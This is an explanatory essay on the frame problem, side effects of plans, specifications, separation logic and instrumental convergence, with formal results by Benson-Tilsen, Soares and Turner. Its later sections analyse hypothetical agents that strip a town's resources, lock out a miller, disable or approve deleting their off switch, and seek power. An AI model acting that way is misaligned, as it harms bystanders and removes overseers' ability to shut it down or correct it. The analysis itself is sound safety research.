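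Thielscher also found a case where predicting the smallest change is wrong, even with causal rules. Closing a switch sends current to a bulb and to a relay, and the relay then cuts off the bulb. The bulb may flash before it goes out. A nearby detector stays on once it has detected light, so afterwards it may be on or off. The outcome with the detector off changes strictly fewer fluents, so methods based on minimal change, including McCain and Turner's, keep only that one. They therefore predict with certainty that the detector detected no light, which Thielscher calls too optimistic. On this view, the aim is to rule out changes that nothing causes, and a caused change may be larger than necessary. A method that always picks the smallest set of changes will therefore tend to underestimate how far a plan's effects spread.

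### Compiling laws into axioms

With the right restrictions, a program can work out the indirect effects in advance and write them into successor state axioms. Lin and Reiter defined the correct result in 1994, but their definition relied on minimal change, and no procedure was guaranteed to compute it. McIlraith's *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (1997) gave a procedure for one class of laws.

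McIlraith's example is the water supply of a power plant. Under one law, water enters a header that feeds the boiler if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally. When somebody turns on the pump, minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks. McIlraith reads the law as a definition of the fluent on its right-hand side and assumes that a fluent changes only through the laws and actions that define it. This law defines only whether water enters the header, so the power supply and the pump keep working.

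The pump house shows how the compilation goes. The sluice and the dam lower the river directly, and no action raises it. The mill stops when the river is low. That gives two axioms:

river_normal(do(a, s)) ↔ river_normal(s) ∧ a ≠ open_sluice ∧ a ≠ build_dam

running(do(a, s)) ↔ running(s) ∧ river_normal(do(a, s))

The second axiom depends on the river *after* the action. Replacing that part with the right-hand side of the first gives:

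running(do(a, s)) ↔ running(s) ∧ river_normal(s) ∧ a ≠ open_sluice ∧ a ≠ build_dam

Under the law, the river is normal whenever the mill is running, so "river_normal(s)" is redundant. Removing it leaves the axiom that somebody previously had to work out by hand. If the designer later adds an irrigation channel that also lowers the river, they need to edit only the river's axiom, and the program then recompiles the rest.

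The substitution ends because the effects run one way, from the river to the mill. McIlraith's procedure requires that no chain of laws lead back to where it started. Two meshed gears, each of which turns if the other does, show why. If both are still, the compiled axioms imply only that after an action, either both gears turn or neither does. The axioms don't settle whether the gears start turning on their own during an unrelated action, such as someone reading a newspaper. Lin's 2003 program can accept such circular rules, but it reports the effect as indeterminate when the axioms don't settle it.

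McIlraith's procedure also assumes that the list of causes is complete, so the designer still has to know every individual cause and what it affects, though no longer has to trace the chains they form.

### When a law forbids an action

A law can also rule out an action. Suppose somebody tries to start the mill when the river is already low. Under minimal change, the program predicts that the river will rise, because a running mill requires a normal river level. McCain and Turner's equation has no solution here, because nothing in the rules causes a river to rise. They correctly conclude that the action is impossible.

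This is part of the *qualification problem*, which concerns the many unlikely conditions that can prevent an action from succeeding. McCarthy and Hayes had run into it when they tried to list everything that could go wrong with a phone call. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, proposed a way to avoid listing such conditions for each action. Their program computes the action's result while ignoring certain laws, then checks whether the result breaks any of them. If it does, the action can't be done.

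So a state constraint has two possible uses. It can produce an indirect effect, or it can block the action, and its wording doesn't settle which. McCain and Turner take an example from Lin and Reiter. An emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and somebody wants to paint the first one yellow too. If the decree produces indirect effects, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. If it blocks actions, nobody can paint the first block. McCain and Turner write the two readings differently:

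- True ⇒ ¬(yellow₁ ∧ yellow₂) produces an indirect effect.
- (yellow₁ ∧ yellow₂) ⇒ False blocks the action.

The same law can even produce an indirect effect of one action and rule out another action. In an example of Thielscher's, a turkey on an open trapdoor can't be alive. Opening the trapdoor under the turkey kills it, but luring the turkey onto a trapdoor that is already open is impossible, because it is too alert to go there. A causal rule of McCain and Turner's kind can't separate the two cases, since it doesn't depend on which condition became true last. Thielscher's relationships can, because the designer includes "opening the trapdoor causes death if the turkey is on it" and leaves out the corresponding relationship for the turkey's movement.

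McIlraith offers some rules of thumb for sorting laws into the two groups. For example, an "if–then" law usually produces effects, and a "never both" law usually blocks actions. But McIlraith admits to having no provably correct method, so the sorting still requires someone who knows what each law is about.

### Laws that cross the boundary

The two uses of laws together give the first workable way to protect the mill. The designer writes two rules for the pump house:

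- river low ⇒ mill stopped
- mill stopped ⇒ False

The first rule describes how the world works, and the second expresses the order that the mill must keep running. Opening the sluice lowers the river, which stops the mill under the first rule, so the second rule leaves no acceptable next state. The sluice and the dam are therefore ruled out, while the hand pump is allowed. The designer never had to mention the sluice in the order, which would apply equally to the irrigation channel.

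Treating an order like a law of nature is odd, since the mill can physically stop, just as paint would stick to the emperor's second block. A designer who wants to know what happens when somebody disobeys needs to keep the two kinds of rules apart, predicting the outcome with laws of nature and then checking it against the orders. For choosing among plans, though, both approaches give the same result, and the agent takes the hand pump.

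If the designer forgets the first rule, the program wrongly predicts that the mill will be running and allows the sluice, even though the order is exactly what the designer meant. Thielscher remarks in a footnote that one can't expect a program to derive an indirect effect if nothing in its knowledge hints at it. McIlraith makes the general point that reasoning about physical systems "is only as good as the model it employs".

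The gap is worse for an optimizer. The sluice fills the tank more reliably than the hand pump, so an optimizer will choose it as soon as it passes the check. The more plans an optimizer compares, the more likely it is to find one that passes only because somebody left out a law.

Limiting the goal to a small region doesn't help here. A designer can order the agent to change nothing outside a boundary around the tank, but the river crosses that boundary, and what happens on the far side depends on the laws that hold there. To enforce the order, the program needs laws about the mill, the cellar and the town's power supply, none of which it needs to fill a tank. Keeping the effects inside the pump house could therefore take knowledge of everything connected to the river, even though a goal about one tank takes little knowledge to state.

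Delayed effects make this harder. Thielscher suggests, as an informal guide, that a single step from one state to the next should cover whatever happens before somebody can intervene. For the falling chair, that step might end before the chair hits the television. If water behind the dam takes a week to reach the cellar, the cellar is still dry in the next state, and checking that state reveals no problem.

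A designer who knows more laws can have the opposite problem. The hand pump also takes its water from the river, but it passes the check because the only fluent about the river is whether its level is normal. If the designer records the level to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre, the hand pump may change it, and then no plan that fills the tank leaves the outside exactly as it was. Winslett conceded that minimal change depends on the language used to describe the world, but thought this unlikely to matter much in practice. That may be true for predicting where the newspaper ends up, but when an agent is ordered to change nothing outside, whether it may act depends on the choice of vocabulary.

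A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are 1,000 fluents outside the region, and each action has a one percent chance of affecting each of them, independently of the others. The chance that an action affects none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real effects aren't independent, and many actions affect hardly anything while a few affect a great deal, so the true chance could be much higher. But adding fluents and laws can only make the order stricter. An order with too few of them permits the sluice, and one with enough to forbid the sluice also forbids the hand pump, unless the designer specifies which changes don't count.

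## Requiring that nothing else changes, from 1993

Software engineers write *specifications*, which describe what a procedure must achieve and leave the programmer free to choose how. A specification usually has a *precondition*, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued in a 1993 conference paper, and at greater length in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995), that such specifications also have a frame problem.

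One of their examples is a procedure that enrols a student in a course. In a simplified version, the precondition is that the course has a free place, and the postcondition is that the student is enrolled and the size of the course has gone up by one. A program that does this and also deletes the student's grades from last year still satisfies the specification, because the postcondition requires some changes but doesn't rule out others. "The tank is full at noon" is a postcondition of the same kind, and both the dam and the hand pump satisfy it.

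If a specification omits a frame axiom, the programmer is free to change whatever that axiom would have kept fixed, whereas in McCarthy and Hayes's phone call example, a missing frame axiom only left a true conclusion unproved.

### Clauses, lists and explanations

The obvious remedy is again to write a clause for each thing that must not change, such as grades and other students' enrolments. A university database with 50 procedures and 200 kinds of record could need 10,000 such clauses.

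A single "and nothing else changes" clause, taken literally, can forbid a procedure from doing its job. If the database computes each student's total credits from their enrolments, for example, enrolling a student has to change the total, which the clause rules out. McCarthy's stacked blocks raised the same difficulty.

Some specification languages instead list what a procedure may change, such as "modifies at most: enrolments, course sizes", and everything else must keep its value. This takes one line per procedure, but it's imprecise. "Enrolments" means the whole table of who takes which course, so the list also permits the program to change which courses other students take.

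The problem gets worse when a procedure changes different things in different cases. For example, when a course is full, the procedure might put the student on a waiting list instead. The "modifies" list must then name both the enrolments and the waiting list, because either may change. This would allow a program to respond to a full course by adding the student to the waiting list and removing everyone already enrolled. To prevent this, the specifier must state what stays the same in each case, which the list was meant to make unnecessary.

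Lists also fail when a specifier combines two specifications, as often happens in object-oriented programming, where a special case inherits the specification of a general one. The combined specification requires the effects of both but permits only the changes that are on both lists. Suppose enrolling a part-time student must also produce a bill. The general specification permits changes only to enrolments and course sizes, and the addition permits changes only to bills. The two lists have nothing in common, so the program must enrol the student and produce the bill without changing anything.

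Borgida and colleagues took their solution from AI. An *explanation closure axiom* names, for one fluent, every action that could explain a change in it. Successor state axioms rest on the same idea. For the database, with a prime marking the value after the call, two of the axioms might be:

enrolled′(s, c) ≠ enrolled(s, c) → call = enrol(s, c) ∨ call = drop(s, c)

grade′(s, c) ≠ grade(s, c) → call = record_grade(s, c)

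Enrolling is not among the explanations for a changed grade, so the enrolment procedure must leave grades unchanged. The first axiom mentions a particular student and course, so enrolling Alice can't affect Bob. To handle the waiting list, the specifier adds "and the course has a free place" to the explanation for a new enrolment. To handle bills, they add the part-time procedure to the axioms for bills, enrolments and course sizes. The limits no longer conflict, because each applies to a fluent rather than a procedure. Going through the fluents one by one also reminds the specifier of effects they forgot to mention. Borgida and colleagues suggested an algorithm that generates the axioms for specifications in a restricted language.

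Lormand had called it implausibly bold to assume that one knows every possible cause of an effect. In a specification, the claim that the listed causes are the only ones is an instruction. If the enrolment program changes a grade, the program is faulty and needs fixing. But the instruction covers only the fluents in the vocabulary. If no fluent records outgoing email, a program that also emails the student's parents still meets the specification.

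### Agents that must not disturb things

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, applied this kind of requirement to agents that make their own plans. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent that must bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint, *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

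Let W₀ be the world before the plan starts and W₁ to Wₙ the world after each of its n actions. C is a condition that may contain variables, such as "file f is private", and θ is any way of filling them in. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every j from 1 to n

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on its left implies the statement on its right. So whatever was private at the start must be private after every step, but the agent doesn't have to make anything else private. Dont-disturb constraints can never conflict with each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. A designer can protect both a fact and its opposite, which forbids the agent from changing the fact in either direction.

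A restore constraint applies only at the end of the plan, and it gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it recompresses them afterwards. In the pump house, dont-disturb(running) forbids stopping the mill for even a minute. With restore(running), the agent could open the sluice if it could restart the mill before finishing.

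Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. If the agent can free disk space only by destroying protected files, it must refuse the order. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file decompressed, it should go ahead. The formula for restore is slightly stricter, since it excuses a mess only when the goal itself implies the mess, not when the mess merely follows from every available plan. Their planning algorithm uses the looser rule and abandons any clean-up task it can't complete.

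### Four ways to deal with a threat

The planner checks each action before adding it to a plan. It works out the conditions under which the action's effects would break a constraint, and if there are any, it tries to repair the plan. In the disk-space example, the constraint is:

dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Everything must either have a copy on tape or still exist as a file. The agent considers deleting paper.tex. After the deletion, paper.tex is no longer a file, so the constraint breaks unless there is a copy on tape. The planner has four possible repairs:

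| Repair | When the planner can use it | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not available, because the file exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false first | Not available, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the constraint stays true despite the effect | Available: copy the file to tape first |
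| Refuse | Always; the planner drops the action and looks for another | Available |

In the pump house example, the planner has no condition to confront, because the sluice always lowers the river. If the sluice lowered the river only while an upstream reservoir was shut, the planner could add "open the reservoir" to the plan and then use the sluice without lowering the river.

Each check takes little computation, an amount that grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Refusing an action can take much more, because the planner may have to search much longer for a safe plan, or may never stop searching.

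Under a restore constraint, the planner first finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds steps to clean up. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner checks those steps too. However, it may first choose an action whose mess nothing can undo, even though another action would have made none. In the pump house, it might choose the dam and then find no way to dry the cellar. Weld and Etzioni could have let it go back and choose again, but this might mean searching through every way of reaching the goal. They found that the problem didn't arise in the cases they tried, because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse, sometimes by design.

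### What the constraints assume

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely, that only the agent causes change, and that every action is indivisible and has predictable results. They also banned state constraints, which avoids the ramification problem. Each action's description must therefore list everything the action changes, as in STRIPS, and the check misses any effect the designer left out.

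The assumption that the agent is alone matters too. Suppose a drought stops the mill while the agent is pumping by hand. The formula compares each later state with the starting state, regardless of what caused the difference, so it counts the agent's plan as a violation.

Dont-disturb also reverses the default that Borgida and colleagues had used. Their specifications forbid all changes to a recorded fluent except those on a list of explanations, whereas a planner with dont-disturb constraints may change anything that no constraint protects. If a designer forgets to permit a necessary change, somebody notices because the agent cannot do its task, but a failure to protect something may go unnoticed until the agent has damaged it.

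Weld and Etzioni had their planner accept *any* plan that reached the goal and met the constraints. They considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores states of the world, but the agent would then have to find the best plan and might need to examine all of them. They made this choice to limit computation, but it also affects safety. If the designer of the pump house rules out the dam but forgets to protect the mill, a planner that stops at the first acceptable plan may still return the hand pump, whereas an optimizer always returns the sluice.

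Weld and Etzioni wrote that their work "raises more questions than it answers". One question was how to limit the use of resources that can't be restored, such as the eggs in an omelette. They suggested requiring the agent to consume as little as possible, but finding the plan that consumes the least can mean comparing every plan, which they had been trying to avoid. They also wondered whether an agent could make trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory, since their approach doesn't let any goal, however important, justify even a slight violation of a dont-disturb constraint.

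Asimov's law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. An agent could enforce the constraints against people's actions as well as its own, but Weld and Etzioni saw several problems with this. The agent doesn't know what people are trying to do, so it might put away something they were still using. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. The agent might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work. Above all, Weld and Etzioni wanted to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete knowledge. Planning researchers returned to side effects in the 2020s.

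### Separation logic

Computer memory fits these assumptions much better than a highway does. A program's memory has a definite list of cells, and a cell normally keeps its value until an instruction writes to it. O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang used these properties in *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures* (2001) to prove that a program doesn't change the rest of memory, without listing what the rest contains. Their system became known as *separation logic*.

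It extends an older logic for proving things about programs, in which {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before program C runs, Q is true when it finishes. The older logic is hard to use with pointers, which hold the addresses of memory cells. Suppose the cells at pointers x and y both contain 3, and a program writes 7 to the cell at x. The cell at y still contains 3 only if x and y hold different addresses. Ruling out every such overlap among 50 pointers would require considering 1,225 pairs.

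Separation logic has a symbol for "and separately". P ∗ R is true if the memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The expression 10 ↦ 3 describes a piece of memory that consists only of cell 10, which contains 3. With this notation, the *frame rule* is:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The rule has one side condition, which is that C must not assign a new value to any variable that R mentions. Now take a program that writes 7 to cell 10:

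{10 ↦ 3} [10] := 7 {10 ↦ 7}

To find out what happens to cell 20, which contains 5, let R be 20 ↦ 5. The frame rule gives:

{10 ↦ 3 ∗ 20 ↦ 5} [10] := 7 {10 ↦ 7 ∗ 20 ↦ 5}

So cell 20 still contains 5. R could describe a billion other cells without making the proof about cell 10 any longer.

The side condition is needed because a program can change which cell R refers to without changing the original cell. Suppose the variable y holds the address 20, and R is "the cell at y contains 5". If the program writes to cell 10 and then sets y to 30, cell 20 hasn't changed, but R is now about cell 30 and may be false.

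The rule is reliable because, in this logic, {P} C {Q} is true only if C can run without a memory fault in every memory that P describes, and using a cell that isn't there counts as a fault. A memory that fits 10 ↦ 3 contains no cell 20, so a program that also wrote to cell 20 would fault, and nobody could prove the original statement about cell 10. Any program with such a proof can touch only the cells in its precondition and any new memory it obtains while running, which together are its *footprint*. The designer doesn't need to list the cells that must stay the same, because the proof already rules out access to them.

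Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, gave the general condition that makes this work. Let f(h) be the set of states a program can produce from the state h, and let h₁ • h₂ be a state made of two separate parts. A program is a *local action* if, whenever it can run safely on h₁ alone:

f(h₁ • h₂) ⊆ f(h₁) ∗ {h₂}

Adding h₂ to the state must make no difference except that h₂ is there at the end, unchanged. A command that reports how much memory is free is not local, because the report depends on h₂.

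Calcagno and colleagues stated the condition for any kind of state that divides into separate parts in a suitable way, so it can be tried outside computing, on the pump house. Let h₁ be the tank, the sluice and the river, and let h₂ be the running mill. Opening the sluice on h₁ alone fills the tank and lowers the river. If this were a local action, adding the mill would give a full tank, a low river and a running mill. But the mill stops, so opening the sluice is not local with this division. The designer can move the mill and whatever depends on it into h₁, but the footprint then grows until it includes everything the river affects.

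In memory, no such law links cell 10 to cell 20, because engineers designed the hardware to keep cells independent, though they haven't fully succeeded. Kim and colleagues, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), tested 129 memory modules and found that in 110 of them, repeatedly accessing one row of cells could change bits in neighbouring rows. A program can cause this while using only the cells in its footprint.

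### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the main obstacle was labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a project to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language. In the first year, contributors wrote nearly all the proofs by hand, including more than 50 in VeriFast, a tool based on separation logic. The project uses VeriFast for data structures with many pointers, which simpler methods can't handle.

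AI has made this work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude, the company's AI model, produced for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. The researchers turned these tests into statements about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

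OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program inside the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

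The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. As EconoTimes points out, they don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. A library that unpacks a file incorrectly but exits normally can still pass. Memory safety is also weaker than a small footprint. It keeps a program out of memory it isn't allowed to use, but the program may still change allowed memory that it should have left alone.

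Such proofs are already beginning to extend beyond RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors and much more common. Like the RISC-V proofs, it is about the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate it.

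Such proofs hold up better under strong optimization than the check for the mill, in which a longer search was more likely to find a gap. Suppose an optimizer writes programs, and a computer runs only those with a valid proof that they stay within a certain footprint. The optimizer can try a trillion programs, and none that passes will write outside the footprint, as long as the proof checker is sound and the real machine behaves like the model.

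A strong optimizer would therefore have to look for differences between the model and the machine. People have already found some. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the program's language. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that runs beneath the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model.

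### Effects that leave the computer

Even a perfect model of memory leaves out most of what a program does to the world. A running program heats the processor and takes time, and attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how long encryption takes. People also act on what a program shows them. Changing one number in memory may change the price on a website, and thousands of customers may respond by buying or leaving. None of this violates the frame rule, which applies only to the state that the logic describes.

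Suppose a computer controls the pump house, and writing 1 to cell 40 opens the sluice. The controller's program has the smallest footprint possible:

{40 ↦ 0} [40] := 1 {40 ↦ 1}

Suppose also that cell 41 records whether the mill is running. By the frame rule, the program leaves cell 41 unchanged. When the water falls and the mill stops, cell 41 still shows the mill as running until a sensor updates it.

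## Why an optimizer uses what lies outside its goal, from 2008

Stopping the mill is only a side effect of filling the tank, whereas the town's electricity can be used to fill it. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* gives a general reason to expect agents to seek such resources. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, and Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* quotes the paper's conclusion: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

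The Arbital entry applies the claim to several imaginary agents, including one whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Although this goal concerns a very small region, the agent would benefit from building a fortress around the button and storing energy for repairs. It would not need to value the fortress or the energy for their own sake, just as people who buy plane tickets usually do so because they want to get somewhere.

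To predict that an agent will gather resources, one has to show that no other plan serves its goal better, not just that resources would help. Paying $20,000 for a ticket would get somebody to San Francisco, but so would paying $400. The claim is also only about most goals. Somebody who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve other people's goals.

In his talk, Soares quotes a related point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a score depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimizing the score will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose the tank and the town share ten units of electricity, and each unit the tank gets makes it slightly more likely to be full. An agent scored only on the tank would give it all ten units and leave none for the town.

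### A universe of separate regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their model divides the universe into n regions, each with its own state. (The region of a goal, in the sense used so far, is then whichever of these regions affect its score.) At each time step the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken there:

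next sᵢ = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, materials or machines, which it divides among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones, and whatever comes back from a region goes into the pool, so the agent can use it in any region at the next step.

The score adds up the values of the regions' final states:

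U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

A strategy is a full sequence of actions and allocations, and the agent takes the feasible strategy with the highest U. Being *indifferent* to region i now means that Uᵢ is constant. The theorems use three more definitions:

- An action is *null* if it yields no resources beyond those the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what the agent put in, and some action returns more. Solar panels illustrate the idea, since they cost energy to make but later repay it.
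- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves spare or has already assigned to that region.

In this model, regions affect each other only through the agent's pool. No law such as "if the river is low, the mill is stopped" can connect two regions, so an action in one has no indirect effects in another. If the agent still uses regions outside its goal, indirect effects can't explain why.

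### Three theorems about taking resources

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and there is a cheap lunch there that is compatible with some optimal strategy. Then, by Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region. Adding the lunch takes nothing away from the other regions, and nothing that happens in the ignored region can change the score, so the agent may or may not take the lunch.

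Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let u be the highest score the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a strategy b for the other regions scores more than u, and a compatible cheap lunch c in region i supplies the resources that b needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i, *every* optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The proof has four steps:

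1. Combine b and c into one strategy, d. This is feasible, because c supplies what b needs and uses only what b leaves spare.
2. Region i adds the same constant k to the score whatever happens there, so d scores U(b) + k.
3. Take any strategy e that has only null actions in region i. It gets no new resources there, so it scores at most u in the other regions and at most u + k in total.
4. Since U(b) is greater than u, d beats e. So no strategy with only null actions in region i is optimal.

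Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δ be the most that the state of region i can change the score. If U(b) > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. Giving weight to a region therefore protects it only while the gain available elsewhere is smaller than that weight.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful because they show exactly which assumptions the argument depends on. For example, they don't require the agent to do damage. A non-null action only has to bring in resources, and profitable trade with the townspeople would count.

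### A universe made of bits

The Bit Universe example shows what the agent does to a region when trade isn't an option. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (permanently used up). In each region, the agent can burn one bit per time step, which turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

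In this example, two regions have three bits each. The tank region starts as 000 and has weight 1. The town region starts as 101 and has weight 0. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time.

If the agent leaves the town alone, it has to get its energy from the tank's bits. It can burn one and use the energy to turn another into a 1. Burning the third wouldn't help, because there would be no bit left to turn into a 1. The best score is 1, so u = 1. If the agent instead burns all three of the town's bits, it gets three units of energy and turns the tank into 111, for a score of 3. No other strategy scores 3, so the town ends as XXX.

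Now give the town a weight w greater than zero. The best strategy depends on w:

| Weight of the town | Tank at the end | Town at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | two 1s, one X | 1X1 | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | one 1, two Xs | 111 | 1 + 3w |

The town started as 101, and the agent changes it whatever the weight, stripping it if the weight is low and rebuilding it if the weight is high. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take this as a warning about people, who have their own views on which bits should be 0. A high weight helps people only if the score matches those views.

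Part of the table follows from Theorem 3. The town's resources are worth 3 − 1 = 2 to the tank, and the town's state can change the score by at most 3w, so the agent is certain to take something from the town if w is below 2/3. The theorem doesn't imply that the town is safe above that. At w = 0.8 the agent still burns the town's middle bit, because that bit is 0 and adds nothing to the score.

In the model, an agent that can get energy elsewhere still gains by taking the town's energy too, unless taking it uses up more than it yields. This weakens the argument that a powerful agent would leave people alone because the universe has so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the average square metre holds about a hundred million joules in living matter. The agent also trades only while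 trade brings in more than force would, so there is limited reassurance in the argument that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals.

The model assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, which no real system can do in general. It shows what a limited agent would gain by taking resources if it worked out how, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it doesn't predict when such an agent will start. They mention building agents that don't maximize at all as one way to avoid the problem.

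### Goals with a maximum score

In the Bit Universe, every extra 1 raises the agent's score, whereas an agent whose goal is to fill a tank can score no higher once the tank is full. But as with Soares's cauldron, that agent can still raise its expected score by making it more likely that the tank is full.

The theorems assume a world without chance, but the same comparison works with expected scores. In the pump house, the agent's best option without the town's electricity is plan B, the sluice, which succeeds with probability 0.99. With the electricity, it can carry out plan C, which succeeds with probability 0.9999. So U(b) exceeds u by 0.0099, and an agent indifferent to the town takes the electricity. If the agent could reach a probability of exactly 1 on its own, Theorem 2 would no longer apply. Theorem 1 still would, and the agent would have no reason to prefer taking the electricity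 or leaving it.

A ceiling does make protection cheaper. Suppose the designer adds c to the score if the town still has power at noon, and d if the mill is still running:

| Plan | Expected score | With c = 0.02 and d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A: hand pump | 0.95 + c + d | 1.02 |
| B: sluice | 0.99 + c | 1.01 |
| C: dam and town power | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Any c above 0.0099 makes plan B better than plan C, and any d above 0.04 makes plan A better than plan B. The tank can never contribute more than 1, so a guaranteed loss worth more than 1 outweighs anything the agent could gain inside the region. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible has no such limit, and with enough resources at stake it will override any fixed weight. Some impact penalties rely on this advantage of capped goals.

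But the designer again has to think of the mill, and the weight on the mill creates a new goal with the same weakness as the old one. The agent now gains by raising the probability that the mill is running from 0.99 to 0.9999, so it might lock out a miller who wants to stop the wheel for repairs.

The agent's off switch is also outside the tank. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that somebody switches the agent off before the tank is full, in which case the tank stays empty. Plan B's probability of filling the tank drops from 0.99 to 0.9702, so disabling the switch would add nearly 0.02, twice as much as going from the sluice to the dam. Soares describes an attempt to remove this incentive by adjusting the score so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone uses the switch. The adjusted agent behaves as if the probability of anyone using it were zero. It won't tamper with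 the switch, but it will approve a software update that deletes the switch as unused code.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Theorem 2 starts from a particular score and a region that the score ignores. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues instead asked what agents would do under *most* scores. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which continues this work, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

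Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the mathematics. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent receives a reward R(s) each time it is in state s. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. V*(s) is the largest total the agent can obtain starting from s. The power of s is then:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

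The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose a pump controller can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently on keeping the tank full or keeping it empty. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six possible orders. The formula gives a controller that is off for good the reward for being off, which averages 2 across the six orders. A controller that stays on can choose the better of two states, which averages about 2.67. If the controller hardly discounts the future, staying on is best in four of the six orders, and switching off is best only in the two where "off" has the reward of 3.

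Turner and colleagues proved this kind of result in general. If the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. Here "most" means that, among all the ways of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as the smaller one. Under similar conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. They also conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

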